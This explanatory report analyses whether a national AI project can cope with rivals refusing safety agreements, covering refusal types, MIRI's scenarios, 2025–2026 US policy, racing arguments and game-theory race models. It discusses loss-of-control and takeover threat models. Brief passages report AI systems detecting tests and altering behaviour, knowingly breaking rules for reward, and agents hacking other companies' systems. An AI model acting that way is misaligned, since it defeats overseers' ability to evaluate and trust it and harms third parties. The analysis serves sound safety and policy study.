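# Whether a National AI Project Can Deal With Rivals That Refuse Safety Agreements

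## What a national AI project is and what it means for a rival to refuse cooperation

In a national AI project, a government controls its country's most advanced AI development and aims to stay ahead of all other states. One safety argument for such a project is roughly that advanced AI may be dangerous enough that states should agree to limit it, but if a rival will not make or keep such an agreement, the leading state should build the most advanced AI first, under its own government's control, and use the advantage to contain the danger. Most of the literature treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival, though China could make the same argument about the United States.

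Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task. In official American usage, however, "super intelligence" now covers all AI. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

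A country cannot make itself safe from AI just by being careful at home. The outcome that worries many researchers most is loss of control, in which AI systems act on goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop them. A system that escaped from a careless laboratory abroad could spread across borders. Care also takes time. A developer that spends six months testing a model gives a less careful competitor six months to catch up, and developers who fear this shorten their testing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts racing first among the factors that worsen AI risks, because developers in a race have less room for caution and are less likely to notice signs of danger.

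How much a competitor could gain depends on the lead, meaning how many months one country's best AI is ahead of another's. A few months hardly matter in most industries, but they could matter a great deal if AI systems take over the research that improves AI. This might lead to rapid progress, which writers call an intelligence explosion. It could turn a small head start into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose one's will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but a government can fear it without being sure of it. That fear is enough to create a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes others feel less safe and respond in kind.

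### Forms a project could take

A government could get control of AI development in at least three ways. It could nationalise the leading companies, taking over their ownership, staff and data centres. It could form a public-private partnership, in which the companies keep their owners and engineers while the state pays for much of the work, provides security for it, and uses contracts to decide what they build and who may use it. Or it could steer chips, electricity and contracts to one national champion until the other companies fall behind.

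Nationalisation would give the government the firmest control, but it would lead to legal fights and probably to the departure of researchers who do not want to work for the state. Backing a favoured company is quicker to arrange, but it leaves the government dependent on executives it did not appoint. Barnett and Scher write mainly about a project that the government controls outright, and add that much of their analysis also applies to looser arrangements, since the goal of technological superiority is the same. A national project can be hard to distinguish from ordinary industrial policy. A rough test is whether the government can order a training run to stop and whether it decides who gets the finished model.

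### Five kinds of refusal

Refusal means that a rival rejects a safety agreement, evades it or secretly breaks it. These behaviours have quite different causes. In an invented case that helps to distinguish them, State A has a nine-month lead over State B. A proposes that both stop training AI above a certain level of capability and let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

B may reject talks altogether. A then learns nothing about what B would accept and has no draft agreement to amend. It can only improve its offer or make refusal worse for B, while maintaining its own defences.

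B may also negotiate only to gain time. Its delegates attend every meeting and always ask for another. If A has paused its own work as a gesture of good faith, it loses a month of its nine-month lead for every month of talks. A needs a deadline, or a temporary freeze that binds both sides while they negotiate. A more generous offer would not help, because B does not want the deal.

B might sign and cheat by moving part of its work to a hidden site. A's ability to respond then depends on how quickly it finds out. Suppose the hidden site works at B's old pace while A keeps to the limit. If A discovers the site after six months, it has three months to respond before B catches up, but if discovery takes ten months, B has already overtaken it. A should therefore focus on verification (checking that a party keeps an agreement without having to trust it) and on having a response ready.

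A fourth possibility is that B accepts the limits but not the inspectors. B may be hiding something, but it may also have honest reasons, since a foreign inspector in a data centre could see military and commercial secrets. A should first try a less intrusive way of checking, such as counting chips as they leave the factory or measuring from outside how much power a site draws. If A races instead, it gives up an agreement that lacked only terms for verification.

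Finally, B may refuse an agreement because A might cheat. B would like both sides to stop, but its worst outcome is to stop alone. Threats and a crash programme would confirm this fear. Reassurance has a better chance of working. A could open its own laboratories first, or accept the limit for a fixed period and let B watch.

In practice, A sees only its rival's conduct and has to guess at the motives. A government that is stalling can raise the same objections as one that is genuinely worried about inspectors. A can partly test which it faces by offering a less intrusive inspection, which a state worried about its secrets has reason to accept, while a state playing for time will probably find a new objection.

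Leaders also refuse cooperation. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, advocated "the rejection of global governance" of AI at a summit in India in February 2026. Rejecting global bodies is different from rejecting a deal with one rival, but an official in Beijing could reasonably read his position as a refusal of the first kind.

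### The responses open to a leader

A leading state that meets refusal has six broad options, and most real policies would mix several.

If a rival refuses to cooperate, the leading state can race ahead, which is the purpose of a national project. It can also deny the rival what it needs, mainly through export controls, which restrict other countries from buying or accessing AI chips. Denial extends the lead without speeding up the leader's own work, which helps if haste is the danger, but it also gives the rival a grievance and a reason to make its own chips. A third option is to threaten sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which a state that bids for AI dominance expects rivals to sabotage its project. Finally, the state can use force, for example by attacking data centres. Such an attack would usually be preventive, meaning that it targets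 a threat that may arise later, so it would lack the excuse of a pre-emptive attack, which meets an imminent threat.

The two remaining options are gentler. The leader can restrain itself first and hope that the rival follows, or it can keep offering a verified deal whatever else it is doing. The standing offer works well alongside denial, because a state that has imposed export controls can offer to lift them in return. It works less well alongside racing, because each month of progress gives the rival more reason to think that the leader wants victory and is insincere about safety.

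Of the five kinds of refusal, a national project looks best suited to a rival that would accept no deal on any terms, or would sign one and break it undetected. If a rival objects only to inspectors or fears being cheated, A has less demanding options to try first.

### Four scenarios and their risks

Barnett and Scher compare a US national project with three other courses the world might take. They write for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not for MIRI as a whole, but MIRI's *Summary* of their work makes the same recommendation.

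They favour a plan they call Off Switch and Halt, in which states would first build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI work anywhere in the world, and later use them for a moratorium that might last decades.

In the US National Project scenario, the government starts with export controls and better security at American companies, then becomes heavily involved in AI development. It aims to keep powerful AI away from China and other potential adversaries while advancing its own, probably to superintelligence and probably through an intelligence explosion. If that worked and the resulting system did what its developers wanted, the United States could suppress competing projects and perhaps force other states into a regime under American leadership. The scenario builds on proposals by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the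 head of Anthropic.

In the Light-Touch scenario, companies stay in charge and the government is mostly uninvolved. The Threat of Sabotage scenario resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the great powers deter one another from building dangerous AI by threatening to interfere with it. This works only if each power can monitor its rivals' projects and sabotage them faster than a rival could gain a decisive advantage.

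The ratings cover four risks, including misuse and bad lock-in. Misuse means that malicious or careless people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. Bad lock-in means a harmful order that lasts, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
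| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The national project rates well on only one measure, because it keeps powerful AI in few hands and lets a single authority impose safeguards. It rates badly on loss of control because it means racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. It also rates badly on war, because other powers would want to stop the project, and on lock-in, because one government would hold unchecked power. MIRI argues that even a victory would not last, because the advanced systems would eventually end up with the power.

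The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, based mainly on the general description of each scenario. They start from the view that building superintelligence soon would lead to loss of control by default. Someone who thinks such systems will be easier to steer would lower the first "High" in the national project's row but keep the other two. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would not remove the risk of war, which comes from what rivals fear, or the risk of lock-in, which comes from who holds the power.

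A bigger limitation when a rival refuses to cooperate is that the table rates each scenario as if the world had already reached it. The halt rates best partly because it assumes the cooperation that the rival is withholding, and its listed drawbacks include "difficult to implement." A leader choosing a policy also needs to know how likely each attempt is to succeed and what would happen if it failed. Barnett and Scher expect the actual outcome to combine elements of these scenarios, and they discuss how a national project might turn into a halt. MIRI warns that the danger of lock-in is more severe if a halt comes about this way, because one state would already have its advantage when the halt began.

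### How near the United States is to a national project

MIRI said the Light-Touch scenario resembled the situation in April 2026. The US government has done more since then, but mostly by getting companies to regulate themselves.

Official support for a national project goes back to November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. The proposal was the first of the report's key recommendations, and all 12 commissioners approved the report. They specifically asked for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for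 a "DX" rating, the top priority in the government's system for deciding whose orders suppliers must fill first.

The Commission recommends a partnership with industry and does not call for nationalising any company. Its definition of AGI includes systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", so the recommendation also covers superintelligence. The commissioners did not propose offering China a safety agreement first and racing only if China refused.

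A year later, Trump borrowed the comparison in his executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order's provisions are much more modest. The Department of Energy is to run a computing platform that joins federal scientific data, the national laboratories' supercomputers and AI models, and to identify at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the aim as doubling the productivity of American science within a decade. Companies take part through research agreements, and the order gives the government no control over what they train. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such nuclear analogies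 are leading AI policy astray, and in this case the analogy mainly obscures the fact that the mission is a science programme.

Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In September, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, the administration chose a voluntary, one-page pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. The companies promise "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes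 it as formalising industry self-regulation, though its text leaves room for later laws.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI, and commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. That window closes in mid-February 2027. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds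 that one member, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and other incidents.

In the most recent step, the task force met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

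None of these measures passes the rough test for a national project, because none lets an official stop a training run or decide who receives a model. Public reporting up to early December 2026 shows a dispute over whether to have a centralised project, but no sign that one exists. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants AI out of the hands of "oligarchs"; the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues the opposite. A secret programme is conceivable, since the original Manhattan Project was secret, but it would need vast numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the companies' current researchers, whose absence would be hard to hide.

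## Strategic arguments for and against racing ahead alone

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for a national project in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, in which he proposed that the US government take over the leading AI laboratories. In October 2024 Dario Amodei suggested a looser arrangement, an "entente" of democracies that would scale up AI quickly, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and use AI to gain "robust military superiority". It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its rivals were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark quotes the proposal at length and calls it a delusion.

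Put together, the argument for going ahead alone has six premises:

1. Superintelligence is near.
2. Whoever has it first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The rival will not accept limits on AI, or will not keep them.
4. The leading state can stay ahead.
5. It can spend part of its lead on safety.
6. It can then impose a safety regime on other states, or negotiate one from a position of strength.

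Amodei has since put more weight on the dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, he warns that AI might seize power, that autocracies might use it for repression and that individuals might use it to make bioweapons. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* (2026) reports that he still wants democracies to outpace autocracies, but carefully, with safety research, transparency rules and export controls on chips. He also wants democracies to avoid becoming like their adversaries, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports his worry that AI weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the remedies more valuable than the warnings, while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay "entirely consistent"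 with what Amodei had said before. In a later policy essay, Amodei wrote that "serious AI autonomy risks may not be far behind" cyber and biological risks, and urged policymakers to act "globally and collectively".

Lawfare reported in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecast. The fund gave him a financial interest in the race he recommended, which is a good reason to check his argument carefully but does not make it wrong. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's dated predictions and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected the US government to treat AI as a matter of national security, but it loosened export controls and made commercial deals.

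### How near and how sudden

Most critics of racing accept that superintelligence may be near. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected timelines have shortened a lot since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived. The paper adds that AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering that an intelligence explosion may be in its early stages.

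Racing makes sense only if AI progress is sudden. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that if AI improved military power gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. They would also see the leader pulling away and have time to interfere. The first state to build superintelligence gets a decisive advantage only if its power jumps before anyone else can respond, and by enough to defeat nuclear deterrence.

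### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and it was well dug in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that if a vast workforce of AI researchers squeezed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. In a very fast intelligence explosion, he thinks a few months might be enough.

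Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, and a nuclear-armed rival is much harder to defeat. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with superintelligence could still defeat one. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single step in capability would be enough for one country to overwhelm its rivals. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need a very wide lead, which is hard to keep because followers can steal a model or train their own on its outputs. New weapons also take time to manufacture. They admit that this is not conclusive, since AI systems might find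 better algorithms so quickly that a small lead grows into a large one.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can now destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's thousands of extra warheads have given it no noticeable power to coerce North Korea. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. In his view, an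 economic boom driven by AI would not change how such crises work.

To escape this situation, a state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike must destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile at almost the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is about 63%. Even at 99.9% reliability, it is still nearly 10%, and one surviving weapon could destroy a city.

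Fearon also lists many ways the rival can make the attacker's job harder. It can use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its attack routes by tossing coins, which no AI can predict. If missile defences improve, it can use weapons not delivered by missile, such as Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, or smuggle small bombs into the enemy country the way traffickers smuggle drugs. If AI makes submarines detectable in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

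Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be real even if it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine. People guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair point, but it supports racing less than it seems to. Fearon points out that if we suppose superintelligence could have any power that physics allows, racing to build it makes little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

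A better reply is that the 100 weapons might not fail independently, because one flaw in a command system could disable all of them. Aschenbrenner mentions "remotely deactivating all the nukes". Fearon answers that disconnected networks are hard to reach, and that a disabled system can be repaired unless the attacker follows up with force or overthrows the government. But he admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge.

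Countermeasures also take time, and a rival surprised by a six-month intelligence explosion might not finish them. But most of them need no advanced AI, so a worried rival could start now. The leader would also need time to build its sensors, drones and interceptors. Fearon's argument therefore looks strong against a lead of months and weaker against a lead of several years. His countermeasures would themselves be dangerous. Bombs hidden in foreign cities might preserve deterrence, but they would create new risks of accident and theft.

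If Fearon is right, the United States could survive losing the AI race, and winning it would not let the country dictate terms to China, so the outcome would matter much less.

### Why the same beliefs give the rival a reason to attack

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage over its rivals. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, an American project to build it threatens the survival of the Chinese state. Chinese leaders who understood this might judge a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories less dangerous than waiting.

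Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader could avoid this danger and find problems with all of them:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but in that case it is not racing, and the leader has no need to race either.
- The leader might keep its project secret, but construction, electricity use and supply chains would probably give it away.
- The rival might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race must be so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

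Spying weakens the case for racing ahead alone, because a rival that can steal the leader's work keeps up. If the leader prevents the theft, the rival has more reason to attack.

A leading state might have a reason to stay ahead even if its rival had no reason to attack. Companies in the rival state could build steadily more powerful AI for profit while their government gave little thought to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. The rival's leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed state over what looks like harmless research would be extraordinarily risky. They think an attack is much more likely if the rival can see that an intelligence explosion is under way.

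Supporters of racing could avoid the trap by making a weaker claim, for instance that superintelligence would bring a large but not decisive military advantage. But then coming second would no longer be a catastrophe, and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, the race would have no finish line.

Fearon's argument does not remove the danger of war either, because leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume. A government that fears a disarming strike may attack first, even if such a strike is technically impossible. A race would bring the benefits Aschenbrenner hopes for only if superintelligence really is decisive, but it is dangerous as long as the rival believes that it would be.

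### Whether a lead can buy safety

The best safety argument for racing is that a country far ahead of its rivals can slow down and still stay ahead. Aschenbrenner writes that a large lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, perhaps by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion or by moving much of its computing power to safety research. It could do this with a lead of two years but not two months.

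The plan depends on the United States first getting such a lead and then keeping it, and Aschenbrenner gives reasons to doubt that it would. He thinks China could build more power plants and data centres, and could easily steal American algorithms unless the laboratories greatly improve their security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three, while stopping the most capable state attackers requires level five. If security does not improve, the leader may fund advances that its rival then steals.

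Critics also argue that racing makes loss of control more likely. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is overall, but they note that superintelligence would be decisive only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Loss of control would also do more harm, because a system that can defeat every foreign army can probably defeat its owner's army too.

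Tegmark calls the race to build AGI a "suicide race" because if nobody can control the machines, both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser. He believes developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and that a few more months would not change this. If he is right, the extra time gained from a lead would be of little use. A commenter on his essay replied that lasting authoritarian rule might be more likely than loss of control. Much of the disagreement about racing is over which of these two dangers is bigger.

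Supporters of racing reasonably reply that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because researchers learn more by studying powerful models than weak ones, and powerful models may do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that pace still matters. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it. They add that many safety methods work by warning of danger, which helps only if the developer can stop.

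Those warnings are also becoming harder to trust. Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. Some have knowingly broken rules to get a reward. This doesn't prove that superintelligence would escape control, but unreliable warnings make it harder for a leader to know when to slow down.

Officials must also be willing to delay for safety. A president who had spent years telling the public that coming second would ruin the country would find it hard to accept a six-month delay on the advice of safety researchers, especially without knowing how close the rival was. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that leaders who fear defeat may accept a double-digit risk of losing control, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

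### Whether the winner could impose safety on everyone else

A leader that builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it still has to make everyone else safe. Aschenbrenner points to nuclear weapons, where the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs, and backed the offer with military power. Amodei's plan similarly combines benefits and threats.

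This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the bargain worked mostly on countries without the bomb and did not disarm the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear how Aschenbrenner's version would work against China. The United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either frighten the Chinese government into accepting American rules or disarm and overthrow it without unacceptable harm.

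The winner would also have to want a safety regime. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers want. The voluntary accord and outside audits agreed in autumn 2026 are some evidence against this view, but they cover what companies do now and don't show how a government would behave after winning the race.

Racing ahead alone also creates a danger at home, because a system powerful enough to dominate other countries would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would make a coup much easier, and that a race would increase the danger because the project would have to be fast and secret, with little room for Congress or the public. Aschenbrenner recognises the temptation to misuse this power and hopes that Americans will rely on "the wisdom of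 the Framers" of the Constitution, but the Framers relied on dividing power, which a crash programme concentrates.

### Whether the leader can assume that its rival will refuse

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind forever. Each side would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would expect the other to do so. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

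Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Because a race could end in war, loss of control or dictatorship, even a state that expects to win may prefer that nobody races. Such a state would break an agreement only if it thought the other side was cheating. The two sides would therefore need enough verification to trust each other, but not perfect verification.

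Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion in stages. They start with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, then adjust the numbers with each argument. A higher number means a better outcome for the state making the choice.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race while the rival holds back | Both race | Hold back while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
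| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but their order matters. In the third row, racing ties with restraint if the rival holds back and beats it if the rival races, so a leader with any doubt about its rival should still race. Restraint comes out ahead only in the last row, where the value of holding back together rises from 3 to 5.

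A rival that refuses to cooperate takes away at least part of that increase. Deterrence might replace some of it, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence is wise. Their argument is convincing against a leader that races without first trying for a deal, but much less so against one that has tried and failed.

Tegmark proposes that each country allow AI tools it can control and ban AGI until its makers can show with numbers that it is safe, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. This would not need a treaty at the start, because countries would do it for their own protection, just as they regulate medicines. The United States and China could later align their rules and press other countries to follow. The plan could work with a rival that rejects treaties but fears losing control of AGI, though it would not stop one that thinks the danger is exaggerated.

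### If the rival races anyway

The best answer supporters of racing have is that if the rival will build superintelligence regardless, holding back does not prevent the danger and only determines who builds it first.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. They also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. If they consider those two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it from 20% to 5% would reverse their decision.

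The decision also depends on how much worse extinction is than Chinese dominance. Suppose China would run the same 10% risk of losing control, and an American victory would end the danger from China without a war. Holding back is then the better choice for anyone who thinks extinction is more than about 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance.

Now suppose China is certain to build it. If the risk of losing control is the same for both countries, the United States should race no matter how bad extinction would be, because holding back would not make extinction less likely. But racing would probably raise the risk. If extinction is ten times as bad as Chinese dominance, racing is worthwhile only while the American risk of losing control stays below 19%.

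Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that kind of certainty unrealistic, partly because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. That may well be true, but it leaves the supporters' best answer standing in the case where it matters most. The answer needs all of the following to be true:

- **The rival is trying to build superintelligence and would do so whatever the leader did.** Refusing a treaty does not prove this. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.
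- **The rival could succeed without the leader's help.** If it depends on stolen or copied American models, racing speeds it up, and the first response should be better security.
- **It matters who wins.** The leader must be more likely to keep control, or its rule must be much less bad. If nobody can control superintelligence, as Tegmark expects, it makes no difference who builds it.
- **Racing does not add more danger than it removes.** This includes the danger that the rival attacks, as well as the danger of losing control through haste.
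- **Winning would let the leader stop the rival's project or make it safe.** Otherwise the rival's system arrives a few months later, with all the risks the race was meant to prevent.
- **Nothing less drastic would work as well.** Export controls, for example, might be enough to protect the lead.

Some of these conditions conflict. To shut down a nuclear-armed rival's AI project, a leader would need something close to a decisive advantage, but the prospect of such an advantage might provoke the rival to attack, especially if the leader pursues it openly.

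Even if every condition holds, the answer supports staying ahead of the rival, which may require much less than racing at full speed. A country with a nine-month lead can keep it by moving as fast as its rival. To justify going faster, its leaders would need to show that a wider lead is worth the extra danger and that they would actually use the added time for safety.

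## Formal models of a race with a rival that may not cooperate

The case for racing depends on the chance of winning, how much danger racing adds, and how bad it would be if the rival won. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how these quantities combine. Researchers who model an AI race usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own, though the outcome can still be disastrous for every player.

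### A race in which teams give up safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, proposed a short model on which much later work builds. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, which chance draws from an even spread between 0 and m.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
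3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.
5. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

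The larger m is, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If m is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains only a tenth of the range between the weakest and strongest teams. If m is 0.5, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by dropping its precautions while the strongest keeps them.

If neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, both face the same problem, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. If one team then cuts its safety by 0.01, its score rises by 0.01 and it overtakes a rival that was less than 0.01 ahead. The chance of such a narrow gap is about 0.01/m. Each extra win replaces a rival's victory, worth s(1 − e) to the team on average, with the team's own, worth s. The difference is se, so the extra wins gain the team about 0.01 × se/m.

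The cut also makes disaster 0.01 more likely in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of 0.01/2. The team keeps cutting while the gain exceeds the loss and stops when they are equal, at se/m = 1/2. This gives s = m/(2e), with a maximum of 1.

When m = 1 and enmity e = 1, equilibrium safety is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time and each team has only a 25% chance of a safe victory. Each would have had a 50% chance if both had taken full precautions. With m still at 1, halving enmity to e = 0.5 raises equilibrium safety to 1 and removes the risk of disaster, because a team no longer gains by cutting corners.

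With n teams the formula becomes s = m/(ne), so more teams mean less safety. At m = 1 and e = 1, five teams choose a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

A national project would merge competing American laboratories. Fewer teams should mean less risk, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging mergers. But only the product of the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e) matters in the formula, so a government that reduced four teams to two would gain no safety if the merger also doubled the enmity between those that remained. The model also gives every pair of teams the same enmity, whereas American companies probably mind losing to one another less than Washington would mind losing to Beijing. Merging friendly teams might therefore remove less danger than the formula implies.

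### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

Katzke and Futerman see the AI race as a trust dilemma, which game theorists usually call a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. In a stag hunt, racing is the better choice only if the rival races, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it is the better choice whatever the rival does. In both games, each side would rather both hold back than both race.

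The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in the order of the two best outcomes. In this example, a joint race is worth 2 to each side in both games, and holding back alone is worth 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint is worth 3 and racing against a restrained rival is worth 4. In the stag hunt, those two values are reversed.

The effect of verification depends on the game. In the stag hunt, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects a payoff of 4q from restraint and 3q + 2(1 − q) from racing, so restraint is better when q is above two-thirds. Inspectors who raised a government's confidence in its rival's restraint from 50% to 80% would therefore change its decision from racing to restraint, even if they might miss some cheating.

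In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that knows its rival is holding back still does better by racing, which gets it 4, than by restraint, which gets it 3. Verification therefore helps only if detected violations are penalized. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty for each one caught must be greater than 2 for the expected penalty to exceed the gain of 1 from cheating. The penalty might be renewed export controls or the other state's return to racing.

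Analysts disagree about which game describes AI competition. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for examining how language models handle such choices, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* rejects the first classification.

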